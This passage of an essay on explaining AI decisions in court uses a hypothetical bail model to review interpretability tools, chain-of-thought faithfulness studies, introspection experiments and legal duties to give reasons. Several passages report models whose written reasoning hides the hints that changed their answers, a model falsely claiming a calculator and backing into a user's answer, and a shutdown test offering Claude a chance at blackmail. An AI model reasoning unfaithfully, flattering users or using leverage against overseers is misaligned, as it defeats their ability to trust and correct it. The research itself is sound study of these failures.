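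The same part also matters for some reasoning. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. But other processing can bypass it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
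| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes in Spanish | Writes in Spanish |

All three tasks required the model to use the language of the passage, but only the first two depended on the part it could put into words. In a similar experiment, the model broke lines of text at roughly the right width although no line length appeared in the J-space. A number appeared there when the researchers asked for the length.

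A bail recommendation could involve both kinds of processing. The model might reason about the missed hearings in a form it can report, while the tone of the police report affects its score the way Spanish affects its choice of the next word. This is speculation, since the researchers did not study such decisions.

More than 10% of what a model computes may be expressible in words, because a small share of the variation can carry a large share of the useful information. The method also looks only for concepts that fit in a single token, so it misses many longer ones. Most importantly, it measures what the model can report about itself, whereas a verbaliser reads the whole activation and might describe things the model cannot. It is unclear how far verbalisers do this, so the postcode may have influenced a decision even if the verbaliser's description omits it. The same is true of an attribution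 graph that omits the postcode.

### One layer of a long decision

An NLA reads one layer at a time. Lin and Chanin list one for Llama 3.3 70B, a model with the same dimensions as the bail model, that reads layer 53 of 80. It could produce a description of up to about 500 tokens for each token in a case file. For a 10,000-token file, that would be up to about 5 million tokens of text for that layer alone.

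The choice of layer can determine what an auditor finds. In the audit experiment, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often included individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

Reading only some of the tokens can miss a suspicion that the model states openly. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had the opportunity to blackmail him. It sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each response, and this suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the responses. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

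More fundamentally, a description of an activation doesn't show how the network combines it with others. When Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem, researchers rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. Only an attribution graph showed that information from both answers reached the final step and that the model's own answer had the stronger influence.

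In the bail model, one description might mention the missed hearings, another might mention the defendant's steady job, and a third, from just before the recommendation, might mention a high risk of absconding. All three could be accurate without telling the defendant whether his job had counted in his favour. To find out, the clerk would have to remove his job from the file and see how much the score for "detain" rose.

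## Is a model's own account of its decision true?

A bail model might give a false answer when asked whether a defendant's job counted in his favour, even though the answer would be in fluent English that he could understand. Asking the model is still the easiest way to try to find out.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. The attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for the last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two accounts differ because the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic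 "in its head".

A bail model that learned to explain detention from judges' written reasons might likewise repeat those reasons whatever had actually moved its score.

The reply about carrying the 1 is an explanation written after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model processes it while producing the rest, so it can help determine the answer. A model can also report on its internal states, for example by saying whether a concept is active in it. Researchers have tested all three kinds of self-report, with different results.

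### Reasoning written before the answer

Written reasoning is sometimes accurate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, its attribution graph contained the step it had written down, the square root of 64. But it could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, and it sometimes claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another version of the problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said he had got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, though its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation that confirmed the user's answer.

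Tracing a graph takes hours, so most tests of written reasoning compare only inputs and outputs. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the basic design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that misleading cues in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Young's version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
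2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that when training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

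Young extended the test to 12 open models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. On average they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The rate depended heavily on the type of hint:

| What the hint says | Cases acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
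| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

A bail file could easily contain hints like those in the first two rows, such as the model's own recommendation from an earlier hearing or the prosecutor's opinion.

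Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to model size. They are higher than the rates Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that newer models are more truthful. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

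The results depend heavily on that definition. Young's main figures come from another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 68.3% and the second gave 98.9%. A model that writes, "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself," and then arrives at C would have mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case leaving out the hint would be accurate.

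A defendant who receives only the final answer may learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the information. The models may instead have kept their answers short because the prompt asked them to select one option.

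Another test is to alter the model's written reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others. A clerk could similarly change "he has missed two hearings" to "he has missed none" in the bail model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still wrote "detain", that step probably wasn't essential to the recommendation.

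Newer models are not necessarily easier to check in these ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring the model than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Predicting the next case

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint experiments will become less informative as models stop falling for planted cues. Some models still fall for them, since hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers in Young's models. Tests that only look for failures also can't measure how much an explanation gets right. Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

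For example, suppose an observer knows only that the small network detained a defendant with two missed dates and no fixed address, and has to predict its output for someone with one missed date and no address. The explanation that one missed date is enough to detain a person without a fixed address leads the observer to predict detention, which is correct, while the official's false claim that one missed date would have meant release leads to the wrong prediction.

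Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most of the questions described a real person from a public dataset and asked for a yes/no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would resign. Each model gave an answer and an explanation, in varying order. Five other language models then acted as observers, and predicted the first model's answer about a similar person who differed in at most two characteristics. They did this once without the explanation and once with it, for 7,000 pairs of cases. The measure is:

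normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed.

Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%). Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

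The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for predictions about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. None of the datasets covered bail decisions, which involve both a prediction about a person and a moral judgement.

Much of the remaining error was not due to randomness in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%. Some explanations also misled the observers. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was highest for the smallest models, but still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

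In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that its principle is not to take active measures when equal numbers would die. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. This would worry a court, because the stated principle was neutral but the sex of the victims had changed the decision.

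When models predicted people's income, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not hiding social bias.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it doesn't describe how the model reached them. An observer who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would expect it to answer similar sums correctly, and so would an observer who knew that it uses two parallel paths. A true explanation can also have no measurable benefit, because the observer might have predicted correctly without it.

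To test whether explanations contained anything only the model itself could supply, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they interpret as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Part of the drop may come from a model having its own chain of thought available, but it also appeared for Gemma 3 models, which do not write one.

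The same figures can support a less flattering reading, that most of what helped the observers was a sensible guess about which facts matter in, say, a diagnosis of diabetes. The models' own explanations gave gains of 30% to 36%. Replacements from other models, which had no access to the first models' internal states, gave 28% to 33%, or around nine-tenths of the benefit.

For some questions in court, good predictions would be enough. If the defendant wants to know whether finding an address would help, a clerk can check the explanation's prediction by running the altered file. That check can't confirm an account of the model's internal steps, such as a claim that it weighed his job against his missed hearings. Explanations that predict well on average can also mislead some defendants, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

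### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A lawyer might ask the bail model whether it had registered the defendant's postcode. The answer is useful only if it draws on the model's activations, since the model could otherwise guess from the file. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can report on their activations by inserting a known concept into them and asking the model about it.

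Lindsey derived a representation of a concept such as "dust" by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, added this representation to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, said yes before the concept had appeared in its own text, and named the right concept. If the concept had appeared first, the model could have inferred it by reading what it had written.

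Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 performed best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a concept in the 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't simply made it more agreeable.

In some failures, the concept influenced an answer that reported no injected thought. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. Even successful answers often included details that nobody could verify, such as how the "thought" felt.

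Another experiment comes closer to testing a model's explanation of a decision. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word, the model said the word was intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, unlike the claim about carrying the 1. But the claim was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

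Better instructions can help a model detect injected concepts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters usually answered no when asked whether researchers had injected a concept, even when they had. After the researchers explained in the instructions how a model might access its earlier states, this model detected 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

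*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. People, too, confidently give reasons for choices that had other causes. If a model detected every injected concept, that would show only that it could detect one strong, artificial signal. To explain a bail recommendation, it would need to report which of many ordinary signals affected the result, and in which direction.

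### Training models to describe themselves

Developers could train models to give better accounts if they have correct ones to train on. One way to get these is to decide in advance how a model will make its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) did this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give chosen weights to different attributes when making decisions. This is like training a bail model to give a missed court date twice the weight of a missing address.

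When the researchers then asked the trained models how much weight they gave each attribute, the models' reports correlated with the weights they actually used. The original models' reports were barely correlated with those weights, so the trained models could not have been relying on general knowledge about what usually matters. Further training on examples of accurate reports made the trained models' reports more accurate. This is better evidence for self-explanation than the addition case, although a few named attributes are much easier to report than everything that might matter in a long case file.

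Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing research tools to produce the correct answers. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What kind of text activates a certain internal feature?
- How would the output change if an activation were replaced with one from a different input?
- How would the answer change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed?

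One of the models trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B was a copy of it. On features it had not seen in training, the copy's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another family, scored 70.3. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 74.1, but only after extra training to convert the smaller model's activations into a form it could use. A copy without the explanation training scored 40.1, so the ability came mostly from that training.

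Li and colleagues see the copy's advantage as evidence of privileged access, and report similar advantages on the other two kinds of question. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related earlier model, scored 77.0, so the advantage may come from having activations similar to the target's rather than from being the same model. The explainer also becomes a separate network once its training begins, as with verbalisers trained on activations, so the target itself still can't explain anything.

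The reference labels came from automatic labelling, so a model trained to reproduce them may also reproduce their mistakes. The question about removing part of the input has a firmer basis, because running the target model without that part gives the correct answer.

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with their own descriptions, including statements of this testable kind, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one." The bail model's equivalent would be "I recommend detention, but I would recommend release if the defendant had a fixed address." A developer could train the model on thousands of invented files and reward it when such statements were correct.

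## When does a mechanism amount to a reason?

Suppose a developer trains the bail model to describe itself accurately, and its output correctly states that it would have recommended release if the defendant had a fixed address. The defendant could fairly answer that lacking a fixed address isn't a reason to jail him. He has learned what produced the recommendation, but not whether anything justified it.

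### Four descriptions of one detention

The same recommendation has true descriptions at several levels:

| Level | Description |
| --- | --- |
| Parameters | The 70 billion parameters and the 10,000 tokens of the file go through about 700 trillion multiplications, and "detain" gets a higher score than "release". |
| Internal features | Features labelled "missed hearings" become active on two entries in the court record and raise the score for "detain". |
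| Input factors | The two missed court dates made the difference. Without them, the model recommends release. |
| Legal ground | The defendant is likely to abscond. |

The first description is complete and needs hardly any interpretation, but it contains nothing that the defendant would recognise. Describing the decision in terms of features adds a concept, which lets us predict that the same features should become active on missed hearings in other files. This description omits the many small contributions that researchers prune from an attribution graph, and it requires interpretation because someone has to choose the label. "Contact with the courts" might have fitted the texts that activate these features nearly as well.

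Input factors are easier to check because the defendant can look at the court record and dispute an entry. But a description at this level leaves out how the network gets from the entries to the score, so the same description can fit two networks that work differently. Someone also has to choose the comparison case, and in the small network that choice changed which factor ranked first.

The step to a legal ground loses the connection to the network. It adds the claim that missed court dates count in favour of detention, which nobody could find by examining the network more closely. The same two missed dates would also fit "he has shown contempt for the court", which a court might not accept as a ground for holding someone before trial, so a person has to decide which ground the dates support.

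### Causes and reasons

Some would conclude that a mechanism can never be a reason, because people can argue about whether a reason is good, while a cause only produces the decision. On this view, even a complete account of the causes would not justify the decision.

The question is difficult partly because "reason" has two meanings. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use a standard distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which show that an action is right or permissible. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because a doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

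The argument is therefore right that a cause of a decision isn't necessarily a good reason for it, but a consideration can be both. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that when a person acts for a reason, the reason is also a cause of the action. If a judge detains a man because he has missed two hearings, the missed hearings count in favour of detention, and her knowledge of them caused her decision. The same could be true of a network if the consideration that justifies its output also produced it.

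### Two networks that agree

Imagine two networks that advise the same court. Network A has a feature that tracks missed court dates exactly, and it recommends detention for anyone with two or more. Network B has a feature that tracks a sign of poverty, such as a disconnected phone, and it recommends detention whenever that sign is present. In the court's past files the two always went together, so the networks have always agreed:

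| Defendant | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two missed dates, phone disconnected | detain | detain |
| No missed dates, phone working | release | release |
| Two missed dates, phone working (no past cases) | detain | release |
| No missed dates, phone disconnected (no past cases) | release | detain |

A defendant's phone is disconnected, and an official tells him, "You have missed two hearings, so you are likely to miss the next." This justification is equally good or bad whichever network the court uses, but the missed hearings produced the recommendation only if the court uses network A. They had no effect on network B's recommendation, which would have been the same if he had attended every hearing.

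Network A has a problem too. Suppose the file contains a hospital letter that explains both absences. A judge who cares about the risk of absconding would take it into account, because missing court while in hospital doesn't show a wish to run away. Network A only counts missed dates, so the letter doesn't affect its output. Its mechanism matches the input factor "two missed dates" but not the ground "risk of absconding". To match the ground, it would have to respond to whatever bears on that risk, and in the right direction. The small network fails on direction, because a fixed address tipped one defendant's score towards detention.

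A mechanism that tracks a useful fact may still not supply a reason if nobody knows why the fact matters. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes a system that might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, so the finding would be a terrible reason to give them less care. Some associations are never explained in this way, and in those cases, Zerilli says, even a detailed account of the system may not let anyone judge its decision.

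A mechanism seems to amount to a reason to the extent that it responds to a consideration that is relevant to the decision, and stops responding when that consideration is no longer relevant. A clerk can test this without looking inside the network, by adding the hospital letter or by giving a defendant with a disconnected phone a perfect attendance record.

### Asking machines for what people can't give

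Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many demands for transparency hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. For example, we don't expect a judge to explain a ruling by describing what her neurons did.

Zerilli and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how a system's parts work, and the intentional stance by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, the intentional explanation is the useful one, and a list of her brain states would obscure it. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form as Mary's, with more beliefs and higher stakes. They would therefore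 rather explain an automated decision by the weight of each factor, or by what would have had to be different to change the outcome, than by the system's internal workings.

In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee proposed letting regulators require more transparent systems in fields such as law and medicine, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this kind of rule could keep better tools out of the fields that would gain most from them, and leave the decisions to people who can't explain themselves at that depth either. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

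In the later paper, Zerilli proposes that an adequate explanation should be brief enough to understand and should predict the system's outputs much better than chance. One of his examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME revealed this, and people didn't need to know the classifier's parameters to see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

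But "he missed two court dates" would meet both requirements for network B until a case arrived in which a defendant was poor but had missed no dates, or had missed dates but wasn't poor. Zerilli considers a similar mismatch, in which an explanation cites race although the model used criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. He grants that the explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. That seems reasonable for an auditor looking for discrimination, but it is less satisfactory for a defendant who wants to know whether he was jailed because he was poor.

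### How well do people know their own reasons?

The double-standard argument depends on people being opaque to themselves as well as to others. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

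Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by applying shared ideas about what usually causes such choices, and that an outsider could apply those ideas equally well. Similarly, explanations from other language models helped observers nearly as much as a model's own. But Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were choosing among identical stockings, so they had no good reason to prefer any pair and had to invent one. A judge who has spent an hour on a case file may know more about what influenced her decision.

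The best-known evidence about judges is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. Across 1,112 rulings, the share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. No judge would give hunger as a ground for refusing parole.

However, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without lawyers, who generally do worse, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that much of the drop could also come from scheduling. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a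 long case just before a break will leave mostly refusals for the end. The study is therefore poor evidence that hunger has such a large effect, and it may not show an effect of hunger at all.

There are other grounds for thinking that human decisions are opaque. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial media coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, even when they try to be impartial. They add that a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then look for a precedent. People are also more bothered by unexplained decisions from algorithms than from judges, recruiters and doctors. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Emma Young (2022) summarised for the British Psychological Society, think this is because people overestimate how well they understand one another.

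### Why the standards might still differ

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be no more transparent than machines, but argues that hidden human processes are safer. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they tend to go wrong in stable and familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill worries that they will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Courts have long experience with prejudiced judges, but none with a bail model that reacts to disconnected phones. This is a good argument for examining the model more closely than a judge, though extensive testing with altered files might be as effective as tracing the model's internal features.

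*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives a reason to look inside a system when explaining its decisions. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing. To prevent the next crash, however, an engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. People can also inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, which in Günther and Kasirzadeh's view makes them more responsible for what it does. Zerilli agrees that malfunctions call for deeper explanations.

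Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that an intentional explanation always exists. An image classifier may depend on an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Any belief someone attributes to it would then be an approximation, and nobody could check how faithful it was. Similarly, a fluent sentence about the risk of absconding might correspond to nothing in a bail model, even though researchers could trace every step of the calculation.

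Other differences come from court procedure rather than the judge's thinking. A lawyer can question a judge during the hearing, show her the hospital letter and hear whether it matters. Once she has given a reason, it also constrains her. If she detains one defendant for missing two court dates, the next defendant's lawyer can ask why two missed dates weren't enough to detain someone else. A higher court can also reverse her decision if the reason is legally wrong.

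Zerilli and colleagues reply that these safeguards are weaker than they look. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and they review her discretion only within narrow limits. Many appeals also need the higher court's permission. But even when a judge's stated reason isn't the full cause of her decision, it can be useful because it gives others something to challenge and commits her to applying it in later cases. An explanation from a bail model commits nobody unless the court chooses to treat it as a rule and to reject recommendations that break it.

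### The charge of rationalisation

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP offer something worse than a judge's reasons. They describe a prisoner who asks a court clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's rulings and sees that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner has none, so the clerk tells him that this was the reason. The pattern fits the rulings, but the clerk has no grounds for thinking that it influenced the judge, and the prisoner might spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference.

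Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". As an example, they imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their grade average and entrance test score. A straight line can approximate the network's curved boundary well near a test score of 165. But at 175, the same line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires about 3.4. LIME avoids this by fitting a new line for each applicant, but then two applicants who compare their explanations may find that neither line gives the right result for both.

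The comparison with the clerk is somewhat unfair to LIME, because he only searched for a pattern in past rulings, while LIME reruns the network on altered inputs, as if the clerk could ask the judge to rule again on the same prisoner with a diploma. Two different lines can also both be accurate, as the two LIME fits to the small network were. The charge holds against anyone who presents one of those lines as the rule the network applied. It is weaker against an expert who suppresses a feature, reruns the bail model and reports what happened. An account that a model writes after its answer, like the one about carrying the 1, seems more open to the charge.

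Babic and Cohen would rather the clerk admit that he doesn't know why the judge ruled as she did, and add that her ruling can be defended on several grounds.

### Justifying a decision nobody can explain

In their 2026 paper, Babic and colleagues generalize that preference. They argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation, and that a reliable model whose decisions people can justify deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials and regulators have given them grounds to rely on it. Similarly, appeal courts review a judge's stated reasons without trying to establish what actually led her to the decision.

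Babic and colleagues' main example is a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 places have gone to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50, including Tom's, to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Explaining how the algorithm works wouldn't settle whether Tom's place is fair, because that depends on moral questions, such as how much weight the queue should give to need, to the likely success of a transplant and to racial equality. The researchers think people should answer these questions themselves rather than hand them to another program.

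A justification can concern the process, the pattern of outcomes or both, which gives Babic and colleagues a partial answer to network B. If poor defendants with perfect attendance go to jail while richer ones with missed dates go home, the pattern is hard to defend, and a court can discover it from the results. But if poverty and missed dates coincide in every file, no such pattern exists, and the court would have a respectable justification for each detention and no sign that something else had produced it.

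Two of Babic and colleagues' own examples suggest that the mechanism still matters. To show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair queue for organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who learned this would rightly trust the queue less, but to learn it they would need to know something about how the algorithm works. The other example is an exception to the rule about appeal courts. They concede that a higher court would want to know if a bribe had bought the trial judge's decision, however good her written reasons were.

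Evidence that a disconnected phone led to the recommendation seems rather like evidence of a bribe, in that it discredits how the decision was made without proving that the defendant should go free. He did miss two hearings and may well flee. But if the judge merely accepted the recommendation, nobody has yet considered whether the missed hearings justify jailing him, and he could reasonably ask a court to do so before it keeps him in jail.

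## What must an explanation do in a court case, and does it?

A court that jails someone on a model's recommendation has to justify the detention, but it rarely has to describe how the model works internally. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reviewed the explanations that US law demands of people. They found that an explanation usually has to show whether certain factors affected an outcome, and how. In a custody case, for example, it may have to show whether the decision took the child's interests into account. The review also includes the three questions that Beaudouin and colleagues repeat, and a clerk can answer all of them for a bail model by rerunning it on edited files. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that AI systems should often be able to meet this standard, though doing so may sometimes be onerous.

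### When the law demands an explanation

Explanations take time and effort, so the law doesn't demand one for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues identify three conditions that usually hold when it does:

- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing about an error would be useful, for instance because a court could correct it.
- Something suggests an error, such as an improper input, a puzzling result or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat.

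A bail decision easily meets the first two conditions, but the third can be hard for the defendant to meet. He has to point to signs of an error before anyone owes him an explanation, yet he may need the explanation to discover the error, for example that the model counted his postcode against him.

Under US law, a person who alleges discrimination must usually produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics can be enough if they show that decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or gender. A similar rule for bail models could require a court to explain itself if its model recommended detention far more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. Someone would have to collect those figures, because a defendant's own file would not contain them.

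In other areas of law, people don't have to give reasons for their decisions. For example, a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone can be liable even if it chose the design carefully. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, the law require roughly the same explanations from AI systems as from people in the same position. The closest human counterpart to a bail model is a judge.

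### The judge's own reasons

European judges must give reasons whether or not they use AI. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) explains that the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to give reasons for their judgments and to disclose the relevant documents they hold. A bail model's output might be one of those documents, but there is no case law yet on what the article requires when a judge uses AI.

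Article 5 of the Convention, which protects the right to liberty, adds a stricter rule for detention before trial. The European Court of Human Rights expects "relevant and sufficient" reasons that concern the particular person, and it criticises courts that repeat stock phrases. A judge assessing the risk of flight should consider factors such as the defendant's home, job and family ties. In *Sulaoja v. Estonia* (2005), the court said that the mere lack of a fixed residence does not create a danger of flight. A defendant whom the small network detained after one missed date could cite that ruling only if someone had told him that his lack of an address changed the result.

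US federal law also requires a judge who orders detention before trial to put her findings and reasons in writing. Juries are an exception, since they can convict without giving reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this as long as other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict. These can include precise questions from the judge to the jury.

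A judge would not meet her duty by copying the model's two sentences about missed hearings and unstable housing into her ruling, if the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira is right. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court's authority to bind people depends on a justification that is specific to the case and that a human judge has written and can defend. He says statistical systems can't supply one because they produce correlations.

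This contrast is too sharp. A judge who detains a man because people who have missed court dates tend to miss more also relies on a correlation. If she learns that he missed his because he was in hospital, she can decide that the correlation doesn't apply to him, but a language model may also change its recommendation after reading a hospital letter. De Oliveira is more convincing when he says that a human judge has to defend her reasons, because giving them commits her to something that others can challenge.

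De Oliveira's proposed standard would permit AI in court only while human reasoning remains "the operative legal act". That may be difficult to enforce. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention a Dutch pilot in which a language model helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. A reader of such a verdict can't tell whether the judge reached her view first and used the model to phrase it, or read the model's draft and had no objections.

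*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that people subject to AI decisions need justifications as well as descriptions of how the system works. A judge's written reasons can provide the justification but won't necessarily show what the model contributed, so some courts and legislators have added separate duties to explain the system.

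### A refused phone contract

The leading European judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk, and she asked the credit agency how it had reached that rating. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice had to decide what that means.

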